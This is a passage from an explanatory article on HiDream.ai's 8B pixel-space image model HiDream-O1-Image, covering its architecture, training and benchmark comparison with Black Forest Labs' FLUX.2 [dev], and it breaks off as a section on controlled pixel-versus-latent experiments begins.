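# HiDream-O1-Image (8B) and its comparison with FLUX.2 [dev]

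## The release and the two models compared

HiDream-O1-Image is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. The Chinese company HiDream.ai released it on 8 May 2026. It has 8 billion parameters. HiDream.ai has published tables in which the model scores higher on five benchmarks than FLUX.2 [dev], a model from the German company Black Forest Labs with several times as many parameters. HiDream-O1-Image makes a picture with a single network, while FLUX.2 [dev], like most recent image models, divides the work among three.

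Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour afterwards. Developers count them in billions, written "B". Both models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). Open weights need not come with training data, and the licence may still forbid many uses. HiDream.ai chose the permissive MIT licence, while Black Forest Labs chose a non-commercial one. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's parameters. Companies, including HiDream.ai, often release several checkpoints under almost the same name, and a score for one does not carry over to the others.

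### The two companies

*Hefei powers China's AI ambitions* (Zhu, 2025) reports that HiDream.ai was founded in March 2023 and has ties to Hefei, a city in eastern China. Its founder and chief executive, Tao Mei, was previously a vice president of the online retailer JD.com and a senior research manager at Microsoft Research, according to a biography from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). ComfyUI Wiki's *HiDream-I1* (2025) dates the release of the company's previous open image model, the 17B HiDream-I1, to 7 April 2025, under the MIT licence. The developers' own report, *HiDream-I1* (2025), describes Full, Dev and Fast variants.

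The 2026 release came while HiDream.ai was raising money. On 19 May, eleven days after the release, the company announced a new funding round and a larger image model. A later company announcement in Champa Meuang Lao's *HiDream.ai Raises RMB 1.5 Billion Series C* put the total raised over about three months at more than 2.1 billion yuan. The fundraising is a reason to want independent benchmark figures as well as the company's own, though it is not evidence against the company's figures.

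Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser founded Black Forest Labs in 2024 after leaving Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models. Black Forest Labs has its headquarters in Freiburg. All three co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced latent diffusion, the design HiDream.ai now proposes to replace.

Black Forest Labs announced the FLUX.2 family on 25 November 2025. Two members, [pro] and [flex], run as paid services, and a smaller one, [klein], had not yet been released. FLUX.2 [dev] was the one model the company offered for download at launch. In *FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs called it the most powerful open-weight model then available for generating and editing images. The developers of both models have therefore claimed the open-weight lead, some six months apart. By late July 2026 Black Forest Labs had moved on to a successor series, FLUX.3, so this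 comparison is between two downloadable models, not the best that either company can do.

### One prompt through a conventional model

FLUX.2 [dev] is a good example of the conventional design. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists five parts: a tokenizer, a text encoder, a transformer, a scheduler and a VAE.

The tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a number for each in a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, a language model, then turns the tokens into vectors (long lists of numbers). Each vector also carries context from the words before it, so the one for "stove" depends on whether the stove is wooden and what stands on it. FLUX.2 [dev] has an unusually large text encoder, a 24B vision-language model (a language model that accepts pictures as well as text) from the Mistral-3 series.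 Black Forest Labs says it supplies knowledge of the world. In ordinary use, the image generator uses the encoder's vectors directly, and the encoder writes no text at this stage.

Conventional models generate a picture in compressed form. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, three for each pixel, and processing all of them dozens of times would take a great deal of computing power. The models therefore use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers and to expand it again. A common type shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at each position, which leaves 128 × 128 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, a twelfth of the original. Researchers call one such grid a latent, and the set of all such grids the latent space.

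Generation takes place in that space, by diffusion: the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. FLUX.2 uses a variant with the name flow matching, and a technical comparison of image representations by Black Forest Labs sets out the arithmetic. Let $u$ be a training image, $E(u)$ its latent, $\epsilon$ a grid of random noise of the same shape, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two in proportion,

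$$z_t = (1-t)\,E(u) + t\,\epsilon,$$

so that $t=0$ gives the clean latent and $t=1$ pure noise. The network $v_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, receives the mixture and the value of $t$, and has to predict the difference $\epsilon - E(u)$, the direction that leads from picture to noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(z_t;t) - (\epsilon - E(u)) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

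In a text-to-image model the network also receives the text vectors, and so the direction it predicts depends on the prompt.

To make a new picture, the program walks the same line backwards. It draws a grid of noise, sets $t=1$, asks the network for the direction and moves a small distance $\Delta$ against it:

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(z_t;t).$$

For example, if a clean value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A step of 0.5 against that direction gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the clean value.

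One step would be enough if the network could predict a perfect direction. It can't at the start, because pure noise is compatible with every possible green kettle, and the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of them all. The first steps settle the rough layout. As the picture takes shape, fewer kettles remain possible, the predictions become sharper, and the later steps fill in detail. This is why image models take many steps, and why the number of steps largely determines how long a picture takes. The scheduler decides how far each step goes. The sample code on *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' page for the model on the download site Hugging Face, uses 50 steps, with a comment that 28 can be a good compromise.

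The 32B part of FLUX.2 [dev], a transformer, predicts the direction. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, process a sequence of tokens and let information pass between them. An image token is a small square patch of the picture or, in this model, of its latent. Because tokens exchange information, the vector for "green" can influence the patches where the kettle is forming without affecting the stove.

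After the last step the VAE's decoder expands the finished latent into pixels, and the user sees the kettle for the first time.

Image models commonly run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. To save computation, Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.2 [dev] to reproduce the exaggerated result in a single run, a technique it calls guidance distillation. The same checkpoint also edits existing pictures, can combine up to ten reference images, and produces output of up to 4 megapixels.

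The weak points of this arrangement are where its components connect. The transformer doesn't receive any detail the VAE fails to keep, most likely small lettering and fine texture, and the text encoder learned its vectors before it was used for image generation. Cai, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) make both criticisms in *HiDream-O1-Image*, HiDream.ai's technical report, and argue that the lost detail limits how faithful a picture can be. Black Forest Labs tried to reduce the drawbacks of compression by retraining FLUX.2's VAE from scratch, a task it describes as a trade-off between how easily a generator can learn the latent space, how good the reconstructed images look and how strongly the VAE compresses them. HiDream.ai instead removed the VAE and the separate text encoder, and trained one transformer on text tokens and patches of raw pixels.

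This also broke with HiDream.ai's own practice. Cai and colleagues' tables list HiDream-I1 as a 17B image transformer plus another 13.5B parameters, and they split the count for FLUX.2 [dev] in the same way.

### What HiDream.ai released

HiDream.ai released the model in stages over a week, according to its model card, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026). On 8 May the company released two checkpoints of the 8B model, the code to run them and a prompt agent. On 10 May it added the technical report and online demonstrations. On 13 May it revised the code and advised using the full checkpoint for editing. On 14 May it added a third checkpoint, Dev-2604, for text-to-image work.

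| Checkpoint | Released | Steps per image | Prompt agent for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image (full) | 8 May 2026 | 50 | Gemma-4-31B-it |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | 8 May 2026 | 28 | Gemma-4-31B-it |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 | 14 May 2026 | 28 | Prompt-Refine |

The name HiDream-O1-Image without a suffix refers to the full checkpoint. HiDream.ai made the Dev checkpoint from it by distillation, training Dev to approximate in 28 steps what the full model does in about 50. Dev-2604 also uses 28 steps but is a separate download with its own code branch and model card, *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 for Text-to-Image Generation*. Cai and colleagues, whose report came out four days before Dev-2604, describe the full and Dev checkpoints but do not mention Dev-2604 by name. The distinction matters because HiDream.ai attributes its debut on a public voting board to Dev-2604, while the rows in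 its benchmark tables are labeled with the full model's name.

The prompt agent is a separate language model that rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. It expands a short request into a paragraph that specifies the layout, the appearance of each object and any lettering. The first two checkpoints use Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, though the code also accepts other language models through an API. Dev-2604 comes with a different agent, Prompt-Refine. Using an agent is optional, but HiDream.ai recommends it for complicated requests.

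### The claim and its limits

In tables that HiDream.ai published in May 2026, the full 8B checkpoint has a higher overall score than FLUX.2 [dev] on GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPSv3 and CVTG-2K. It also scores higher in both English and Chinese on LongText-Bench, which has no combined score. GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether a picture matches its prompt, with GenEval using short prompts about objects, colours and positions and DPG-Bench using long, dense ones. HPSv3 is a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench measure how accurately a model renders text inside a picture.

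HiDream.ai never states in its report that HiDream-O1-Image beats FLUX.2 [dev]. In the abstract, Cai and colleagues write that the 8B model "achieves performance parity with or even surpasses" much larger ones, giving Qwen-Image, which they count at 27B, as their example. FLUX.2 [dev] has a row in each of the report's five tables, but the surrounding discussion doesn't mention it. The report names it elsewhere only in a reproduced social media post from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the voting board. According to EqualOcean's *HiDream.ai announces completion of a new round of hundred-million-level financing* (2026), Ting Yao, HiDream.ai's chief technology officer, did say publicly that the open model had surpassed FLUX.2 [dev], but he too was referring to the votes. "HiDream beats FLUX.2" can therefore refer to the results in the tables or to the votes, which are different kinds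 of evidence about different checkpoints.

The claim is also limited to overall scores, and FLUX.2 [dev] still leads on a few components, such as colour on GenEval. The claim doesn't extend to editing either. Cai and colleagues compare HiDream-O1-Image with other models on two editing benchmarks and on their own test set for placing given people and objects in new scenes. They don't include FLUX.2 [dev] in any of the three comparisons, although it can do both tasks. The editing tables include its predecessor, FLUX.1 Kontext, instead.

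FLUX.2 [dev] is four or seven times the size of HiDream-O1-Image, depending on whether its text encoder is counted. Black Forest Labs calls it a 32B model, counting only the image transformer. HiDream.ai's tables include the text encoder and list it as "24B + 32B", or 56B in total. The second count is fairer for these two designs, because HiDream-O1-Image's 8B transformer processes the prompt as well as generating the picture. By the same logic, when Gemma-4-31B-it rewrites the prompt for HiDream-O1-Image, the total is 39B parameters, even though the language model runs only once per prompt and not at every step. FLUX.2 [dev] has a similar option, which the Diffusers documentation calls caption upsampling, so a fair test would use prompt rewriting for both models or for neither.

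The same tables also list HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, which has "200B+" parameters and scores slightly higher than the 8B model on all five benchmarks. Cai and colleagues present this as proof that their design scales, but the gains are small for a model at least 25 times as large. On GenEval, the overall score rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, so the tables are only weak evidence that the design scales.

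HiDream.ai has not released the Pro weights. It launched the model on 19 May 2026. TMTPost's *HiDream.ai Launches 200B-Parameter Image Model, Secures Nine-figure Yuan in Funding* (2026) covered the launch, as did EqualOcean, which described Pro as closed-source in an article with an "AI Author" byline. In August 2026 the model card still listed no download for Pro. The company also withheld the weights of its next model, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, which it launched in June. 智东西's *国产厂商第一，全球第二！我用海外最强生图模型，试出了这匹黑马的真实段位* (2026), a review in a Chinese technology outlet, listed a website and an API for version 1.5 but gave download links only for the open HiDream-O1-Image. 梁 (2026), in *HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 刷新国产图像生成模型纪录*, also calls 1.5 a closed version. High scores and rankings for Pro or 1.5 are therefore not evidence about the 8B model, the only one of the three that outsiders can download and test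 against FLUX.2 [dev] on their own machines.

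## How HiDream-O1-Image works and was trained

HiDream-O1-Image generates images with one transformer, which HiDream.ai calls the Unified Transformer (UiT). The transformer takes the prompt, any reference images and the unfinished image as one sequence of tokens, and at each step it estimates the finished image in pixels. The technical report by Cai and colleagues is the main source on the design and almost the only one on the training. Outside programmers have since adapted the model to their own software, and their documentation gives some settings that the report omits.

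### From the request to a sequence of tokens

Users can switch on a prompt agent, which first generates a chain of thought about the layout, the objects, the physics of the scene and any lettering, and then writes a finished prompt in English, whatever the language of the request. According to the model card, the agent's output has three fields, `prompt`, `reasoning` and `resolved_knowledge`, and the user passes only the prompt to the image model. The agent should help most when a request leaves something to be inferred. For instance, if the user asks for a blackboard with the chemical formula of water, the agent can put "H2O" into the prompt, so the image model only has to draw it.

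Cai and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the prompt agent on examples of good reasoning. But the model card's instructions for the full and Dev checkpoints use Google's general-purpose Gemma release, run through HiDream.ai's script. The fine-tuned agent may be Prompt-Refine, the one for Dev-2604, though the report doesn't name it. ComfyUI, a program for assembling image workflows from ready-made blocks, supplies a smaller Gemma model for the same job. Two people using the prompt agent can therefore send quite different prompts to the same checkpoint.

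The finished prompt is split into tokens from the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the vision-language model HiDream.ai started from. In FLUX.2 [dev], a separate text encoder processes the prompt's tokens and passes the resulting vectors to the image transformer. HiDream-O1-Image instead looks up a starting vector for each token, then uses the same layers both to relate "green" to "kettle" and to draw the kettle.

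When a user wants to edit a photograph or place a particular person in a new scene, SigLIP-2, a vision encoder, turns each reference picture into tokens that describe its content. A learned projection then converts these into vectors of the kind the transformer uses. HiDream.ai accurately advertises the model as free of external VAEs and "disjoint" text encoders, but SigLIP-2 is still a separate encoder. If source photographs reach the transformer only through SigLIP-2, any fine detail that its tokens don't preserve is lost, which is the same kind of loss that HiDream.ai criticises in VAEs. This doesn't affect text-to-image work, the subject of the comparison with FLUX.2 [dev], because it involves no reference picture.

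*Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a pixel-space model as one in which both the noisy image and the training target consist of raw pixels. The references may enter in another form, so this arrangement fits the definition, and the survey uses HiDream-O1-Image as a representative example. The documentation of DiffSynth-Studio, a third-party toolkit for running and training image models, confirms the single-network design. The toolkit loads the whole model as one Qwen3-VL object, which does the work of the VAE, the image transformer and the text encoder. ComfyUI's guide may confuse readers because it ends the workflow with a block called "VAEDecode", but it also states that the model has no external VAE, so the block presumably just converts the pixels into the program's usual image format.

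The unfinished picture is the last part of the sequence. The program cuts it into square patches that don't overlap, and a learned layer converts each patch into one token. With patches $P$ pixels wide, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens. Cai and colleagues give no value for $P$ where they describe the patches. The choice matters a good deal, because a transformer compares every image token with every other, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of $N$. The table works through three possible sizes for an image of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. They are illustrations and not HiDream.ai's setting.

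| Patch width $P$ | Numbers in one patch ($3P^2$) | Image tokens | Pairs of image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 768 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 32 | 3,072 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 64 | 12,288 | 1,024 | 1 million |

Large patches mean the model needs much less compute to run, but each token has to represent thousands of colour values, which affects what the network should predict.

### Predicting the picture instead of the direction

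Cai and colleagues mix picture and noise in the same way as the conventional models, but with the clock reversed. In their notation $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ the clean image. If $x$ is the clean image and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy image is

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

FLUX.2's network predicts the direction between noise and picture. HiDream-O1-Image's network predicts $x$ itself, the clean picture, and the program calculates the direction from that. The direction from noise to picture is $v = x - \varepsilon$. Solving the mixing formula for the noise gives $\varepsilon = (x_t - t\,x)/(1-t)$, and therefore

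$$v = x - \frac{x_t - t\,x}{1-t} = \frac{x - x_t}{1-t}.$$

Every term on the right is available during generation if the network's estimate replaces $x$. The program then takes a step of size $\Delta$ along the line, $x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\,v$, and runs the network again.

For example, one colour value of a pixel might have a clean value of $x = 0.8$ and a noise value of $\varepsilon = -0.4$. At $t = 0.25$, the noisy value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. If the network correctly predicts 0.8, the direction is (0.8 + 0.1)/0.75 = 1.2, which matches the true direction, $x - \varepsilon$. A step of 0.05 then moves the pixel from −0.1 to −0.04. If the network predicted 0.5 instead, the direction would be 0.8 and the pixel would move to −0.06, but later steps could correct the error.

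Predicting the direction is harder for a network with limited capacity than predicting the clean image, although mathematically each can be calculated from the other. The direction contains the noise, which has no pattern, so for a patch 32 pixels wide one token has to carry 3,072 unrelated random numbers. A clean patch of the same size is mostly smooth surface with perhaps an edge or a stroke of a letter, which takes far fewer numbers to describe. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) credits this argument to the researchers Li and He, whose model JiT is a plain transformer on pixel patches. They found that training with large patches failed when the network predicted the direction, but that they could use patches up to 64 pixels wide on 1,024 × 1,024 images when it predicted the clean image.

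Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) qualify this slightly in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In a larger experiment, they converted an existing latent-space model to work on pixels and tried both targets. Training was stable with both, probably because the converted model could already generate images, but predicting the clean image gave better benchmark scores throughout. HiDream.ai started from a model that had never generated images, so its situation is closer to Li and He's, and its choice to predict the clean image looks well founded.

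### How much noise

The released software doesn't follow the report's noise formula exactly. In the formula the noise has a standard deviation of 1. DiffSynth-Studio multiplies it by 8.0 for the full model and recommends 7.5 for Dev, while HiDream.ai's own model card lists a default of 7.5. With a noise scale $\gamma$ the formula becomes

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\gamma\,\varepsilon .$$

The rule for the direction stays the same, because $(x-x_t)/(1-t)$ now equals $x-\gamma\varepsilon$. For the pixel above, a scale of 8 changes the noise value to −3.2 and the noisy value to −2.2. The direction is then (0.8 + 2.2)/0.75 = 4.0, which is still the clean value minus the scaled noise.

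The noise is this strong because neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same colour, whereas their noise values are independent. Averaging a block of 8 × 8 pixels therefore barely changes the colour but shrinks the noise by a factor of eight, the square root of 64. With noise of ordinary strength, the rough layout of a large picture would remain visible even at small values of $t$, and the network would get little training in generating a layout. Jiang and colleagues calculate that with a VAE that shrinks each side by eight, as is common, a noise scale of 8 would make the pixel and latent tasks equally hard if resolution were the only difference between them.

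HiDream.ai's values are close to that theoretical figure, but the figure was not the best scale in Jiang and colleagues' own test. They tried scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 2 scored highest, with 0.755 on GenEval against 0.732 for 8. Their model had trained on latents with ordinary noise before switching to pixels, so a smaller change may have suited it better. The result shows that theory alone can't determine the right scale, and Cai and colleagues don't report how they chose theirs.

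### One sequence, two attention rules

Inside the transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that the network computes afresh for every input. Language models use causal attention, which lets a word draw on the words before it but not those after it, because the model has to learn to predict the next word without access to it. Image transformers normally have no such restriction, since the top left corner of a picture doesn't meaningfully come before the bottom right.

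HiDream-O1-Image applies both rules in one sequence. Text and reference tokens draw only on the tokens before them, while image tokens draw on every token, including other image tokens. A patch on the kettle's spout can therefore reflect the whole prompt, the handle and the stove. The vector for "kettle" in the prompt reflects "green", which comes before it, but not the stove, which is mentioned later. The image tokens make up for this by drawing on all the words at once.

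The causal rule preserves the conditions under which Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned language. Cai and colleagues also kept the rest of that model's structure. They added an input layer that turns patches into tokens and an output layer that turns tokens back into patches, and they supply the value of $t$ as one extra token. If the prompt comes before that token and the image patches, the prompt's vectors stay the same from step to step, so a program could compute them once and reuse them.

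HiDream-O1-Image has no separate text encoder, but it got its initial language and vision abilities from an 8B model that another company had already trained. FLUX.2 [dev] also gets its language ability from a pretrained vision-language model, which is larger. The difference is that HiDream.ai kept training the language layers together with image generation, so that they could adapt to it.

### Where the patches meet

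After the last layer, a single linear function converts each image token back into the pixels of its patch, separately from the other patches. The patches have already exchanged information through attention, but this final step doesn't force colours to match across patch boundaries, so a faint grid can appear in the picture.

ComfyUI's developers evidently ran into this problem, since ComfyUI's *HiDreamO1PatchSeamSmoothing* documents a block that removes seams from HiDream-O1 images. During the later part of generation, the block runs the model several times with the patch grid shifted differently each time, then averages the results. A boundary in one run therefore falls inside a patch in another, but the extra runs make generation slower. ComfyUI labels the block experimental but turns it on by default in its workflow for the full model.

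Jiang and colleagues found the same defect in their own model and traced it to the output layer. With everything else fixed, a linear output layer left visible grid lines. A small convolutional network, which mixes neighbouring patches before it produces pixels, gave smoother transitions and scored higher on DPG-Bench (87.5 against 86.2). This network has about 10 million parameters, so it would add little to a model of 8 billion. HiDream.ai's choice of the simplest possible output layer therefore seems to reduce picture quality, though the experiment was on a different model.

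### What the training rewards

During pre-training the network receives noisy pictures with their captions, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce a combined error, the loss. Cai and colleagues name three components and don't write out the formula. Their description amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}},$$

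where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two additions.

The flow-matching part measures how far the prediction is from the truth, number by number. JiT predicts the picture but measures the error in the direction. Let $\hat{x}$ be the predicted picture and $\hat{v}$ the direction that follows from it. Subtracting the true direction gives

$$\lVert \hat{v} - v \rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

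The same error therefore adds more to the loss as the picture nears completion. An error of 0.1 in one pixel adds about 0.018 at $t = 0.25$ and 1.0 at $t = 0.9$. Cai and colleagues describe a "flow matching loss for image prediction", which could mean this version or a direct comparison of the two pictures.

Comparing pixel values is a crude way to compare pictures. If the network draws the grain of the wooden stove perfectly but one pixel too far to the left, the error is large, and a featureless brown surface may score better. The other two components address this. LPIPS feeds both pictures into a network trained to recognise images and compares the patterns of activity inside it, which correspond better to what people notice. The DINO component does the same with a vision network that was trained on unlabelled photographs and responds more to objects and their arrangement. Cai and colleagues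 justify adding these components by saying that diffusion on pixels captures fine detail but has difficulty keeping a whole scene coherent.

These comparisons are easy to add here because the network outputs a complete picture at every training step. In a latent-space model, the VAE would first have to decode the prediction. Predictions from almost pure noise are inevitably blurred, so it makes little sense to expect realistic texture in them. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026), which describes another pixel-space model, gives LPIPS a weight of 0.1 and applies it only when $t$ is at least 0.3, presumably for this reason. Cai and colleagues mention neither a weight nor such a threshold.

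### The training pictures

HiDream.ai collected its images from the public web and from licensed collections, and deliberately included many slides, posters, documents and other text-heavy images. For editing, it used public datasets, before-and-after pairs it synthesised, and frames from the same video in which an object moves or the background changes. To train the model to keep subjects recognisable, it gathered photographs of the same person or object in different settings. For storyboards, it used multi-panel grids from the web and from video clips.

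The company then removed near-duplicates, which waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise images. Comparing every pair of images is impractical because a billion images form about 500 quadrillion pairs. HiDream.ai used SSCD, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers and gives copies of a picture similar values. The company defined 16,000 clusters using 2 million of the images and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, this would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 16,000. It kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, which removed about 20% of the collection.

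Automatic filters removed images that were sexual or otherwise inappropriate, had conspicuous watermarks, or scored low for beauty or technical quality. One quality test temporarily saved each image as a JPEG and divided the file size by the number of pixels. JPEG compresses empty or blurred pictures to very small files, so an unusually low result suggests an image with little detail to learn from. For editing pairs and sets of photographs, a vision-language model also checked that the change made sense and that the person or object was the same.

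Qwen3-VL, from the same family as the model's backbone, wrote the training captions. It received each image's tags, source description and any text a program had recognised in it, and produced descriptions of varying length. For pages of text, it had to preserve the wording and reading order. HiDream.ai's sample prompts start with a camera distance, an angle and a viewpoint ("medium shot, eye-level, front view"), followed by a long, literal inventory of the scene. A model trained on descriptions like these will probably respond best to prompts in the same style, so besides reasoning, the prompt agent can rewrite casual requests to match the training captions.

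### From small pictures to large ones

Pre-training had three stages, and two rounds of further training followed.

| Stage | Image size | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training I | 512 × 512 | Image–text pairs, on a scale of billions, and plain text | Connect pictures with language |
| Pre-training II | 1,024 × 1,024 | The same tasks, plus editing and reference pictures | Finer detail and new tasks |
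| Pre-training III | 2,048 × 2,048 | Only images above this resolution | Fine detail at full size |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not given | Several hundred thousand selected samples | Appearance and realism |
| Reinforcement learning | Not given | Scores from reward models | Preferences, text and accuracy |

Training image sizes increase in stages to save compute. With a fixed patch width, a 2,048 × 2,048 image has 16 times as many tokens as a 512 × 512 image, and 256 times as many pairs of tokens. The model can learn to recognize objects from small images with far less compute, then learn fine details such as reflections from larger ones. Cai and colleagues kept each image's original proportions throughout so that the model can also produce images that aren't square.

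In the first two stages, the model also continued to train on predicting text and answering questions about images. This helps preserve the language skills it inherited and depends on, since a network trained only on a new task tends to lose its old abilities. But Yan and colleagues explain that tasks trained together can interfere with each other. Each task produces a gradient, the direction in which it would change the shared parameters, and where two gradients point in opposing directions, progress on one task undoes progress on the other. They expect the conflict to be worse with raw pixels, which generate a denser training signal than latents do. The remedies they list include training in stages and using separate attention rules for text and images. HiDream.ai uses both but has not published any measurement of how well they worked.

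For fine-tuning, HiDream.ai selected images for their composition, lighting and realism. It also changed how often the model trains at each noise level. Pre-training drew $t$ from a logit-normal distribution, which favours middling values and rarely picks the extremes. Cai and colleagues don't give its settings, but *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* uses the same kind of distribution with a mean of −0.8 and a spread of 0.8, which puts only about 0.3% of draws above $t=0.8$. Fine-tuning drew $t$ uniformly, so 20% of draws were above 0.8, where the picture is nearly finished and the network has only textures and small letters left to correct.

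### Reinforcement learning

Up to this point the model had learned by imitating pictures. In the last round HiDream.ai had it generate its own and reinforced the better ones, with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The method produces a group of images for the same prompt, and scoring models assign each image $i$ a reward $r_i$. In its standard form, GRPO then calculates how far each image is above or below its group,

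$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and changes the parameters so that images with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Four kettles with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. The best one gets a value of +1.5, the next +0.3, and the last two −0.9 each. Because the comparison stays within one prompt, a hard prompt doesn't count against the model as long as some attempts succeed better than others.

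Cai and colleagues list four rewards: text accuracy, measured by a text-recognition program; aesthetic quality; how closely the image follows the instructions; and the quality of the reasoning. They combine these into one score but don't identify the reward models or give the weight of each reward. They classify this stage as "human feedback", although programs compute the scores and people influence them only through any human judgments used to train those programs.

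Three of the four rewards correspond to what HiDream.ai's five benchmarks measure: lettering, predicted preference and fidelity to the prompt. Training a model for qualities that users want is legitimate, and there is no sign that HiDream.ai trained on the benchmarks' own prompts. The overlap matters for the comparison with FLUX.2 [dev] because a model trained with automatic judges may do better with other automatic judges than with people. High scores on these benchmarks therefore need support from human votes.

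Reinforcement learning also makes the scores harder to explain. Cai and colleagues attribute the model's accurate lettering to the absence of a VAE and a separate text encoder. But the model was also trained on an unusually large share of posters and documents, with captions that preserved their wording, and it was rewarded for legible text. Any of these could account for much of the result, and the report's comparison of finished models can't separate their effects from the effect of working on pixels.

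### How Dev learned to need fewer steps

HiDream-O1-Image-Dev is a student of the full model. Cai and colleagues trained it with a loss in three parts,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DMD}} + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} .$$

The main part is distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains the student to make pictures that resemble, as a population, those the teacher would make. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's picture for each prompt. In the standard method, the program adds noise to one of the student's pictures. The teacher and a helper network trained on the student's output then each predict how to remove the noise. The difference between their predictions shows how the student should change to produce pictures more typical of the teacher.

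The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$, is the ordinary diffusion loss, which Cai and colleagues kept to stabilize training. The adversarial part is meant to make the images sharper. A discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, uses features from the frozen teacher to assess the student's output, and the student is trained to fool it. Dev therefore learns from real photographs as well as from the teacher's pictures, so it may do better or worse than the full model in tests.

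Dev runs the network 28 times for each picture, compared with about 100 times for the full model. The model card's settings for the full model are 50 steps and a guidance scale of 5.0, and guidance ordinarily doubles the work at each step. Dev takes 28 steps with guidance switched off. DiffSynth-Studio uses a guidance scale of 4.0 for the full model, so the same checkpoint can produce somewhat different pictures depending on the software.

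Users can also mix the full model and Dev. ComfyUI links to a LoRA, a compact add-on file, by the independent developer Kijai that contains the difference between the two models. With it, users can apply the distillation to the full model at any strength, and a similar file exists for Dev-2604. Pictures made this way come from neither of HiDream.ai's checkpoints, so they are weak evidence about the official scores. It remains unclear how HiDream.ai trained Dev-2604 itself.

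### What HiDream.ai has not published

The report is fairly detailed about the order of the training but vague about its size. Cai and colleagues mention "billions of image-text pairs" in the first stage but don't give an exact number of images for any stage or say how much computing power the training took. They say the first stage used a "large batch size" but give no figure. They also omit the loss weights for pre-training and for the distillation of Dev. Companies often withhold such details, but *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* lists its LPIPS weight, noise distribution and optimiser settings in one table.

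Because of these omissions, outsiders can't repeat the original training with one part changed, such as using a VAE instead of raw pixels. Evidence about the effect of such a change has to come from other models. People can still use and modify the model, and DiffSynth-Studio supplies scripts for further training of both the full and Dev checkpoints.

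## Controlled experiments on generating pixels directly

Cai and colleagues write that HiDream-O1-Image's accuracy in rendering text "stems directly from our end-to-end pixel-space generative framework". Researchers normally support such a causal claim with an ablation, in which they train the same model with and without one change and compare the results. HiDream.ai has published no ablation, only a comparison of finished models. Besides whether they generate pixels directly, HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] differ in their training images, starting language models, reinforcement learning and prompt rewriting.

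Scores in HiDream.ai's own tables are a reason to be cautious about attributing differences between models to the VAE. Z-Image, a model from Alibaba, uses the VAE of FLUX.1, the generation before FLUX.2. On the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, its fast version, Z-Image-Turbo, scores 0.926, while FLUX.1 [dev] scores 0.005. Since both use the same VAE, the whole difference must come from something else, presumably the training data and the text encoder.

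The missing ablation would train two models from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with the same pictures, captions and rewards, one using raw pixels and the other latents. Even the first training stage, at 512 × 512 pixels, would have been informative. Testing the removal of the text encoder would require a separate pair of runs, because HiDream.ai removed it and switched to pixels at the same time. The experiments below concern pixels and latents in other models, and none of them isolates the effect of the text encoder.

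### What the network should predict

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) tested having a model predict the clean picture, an approach HiDream.ai later adopted. They trained their plain transformer, JiT, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The model received a category instead of a written prompt.

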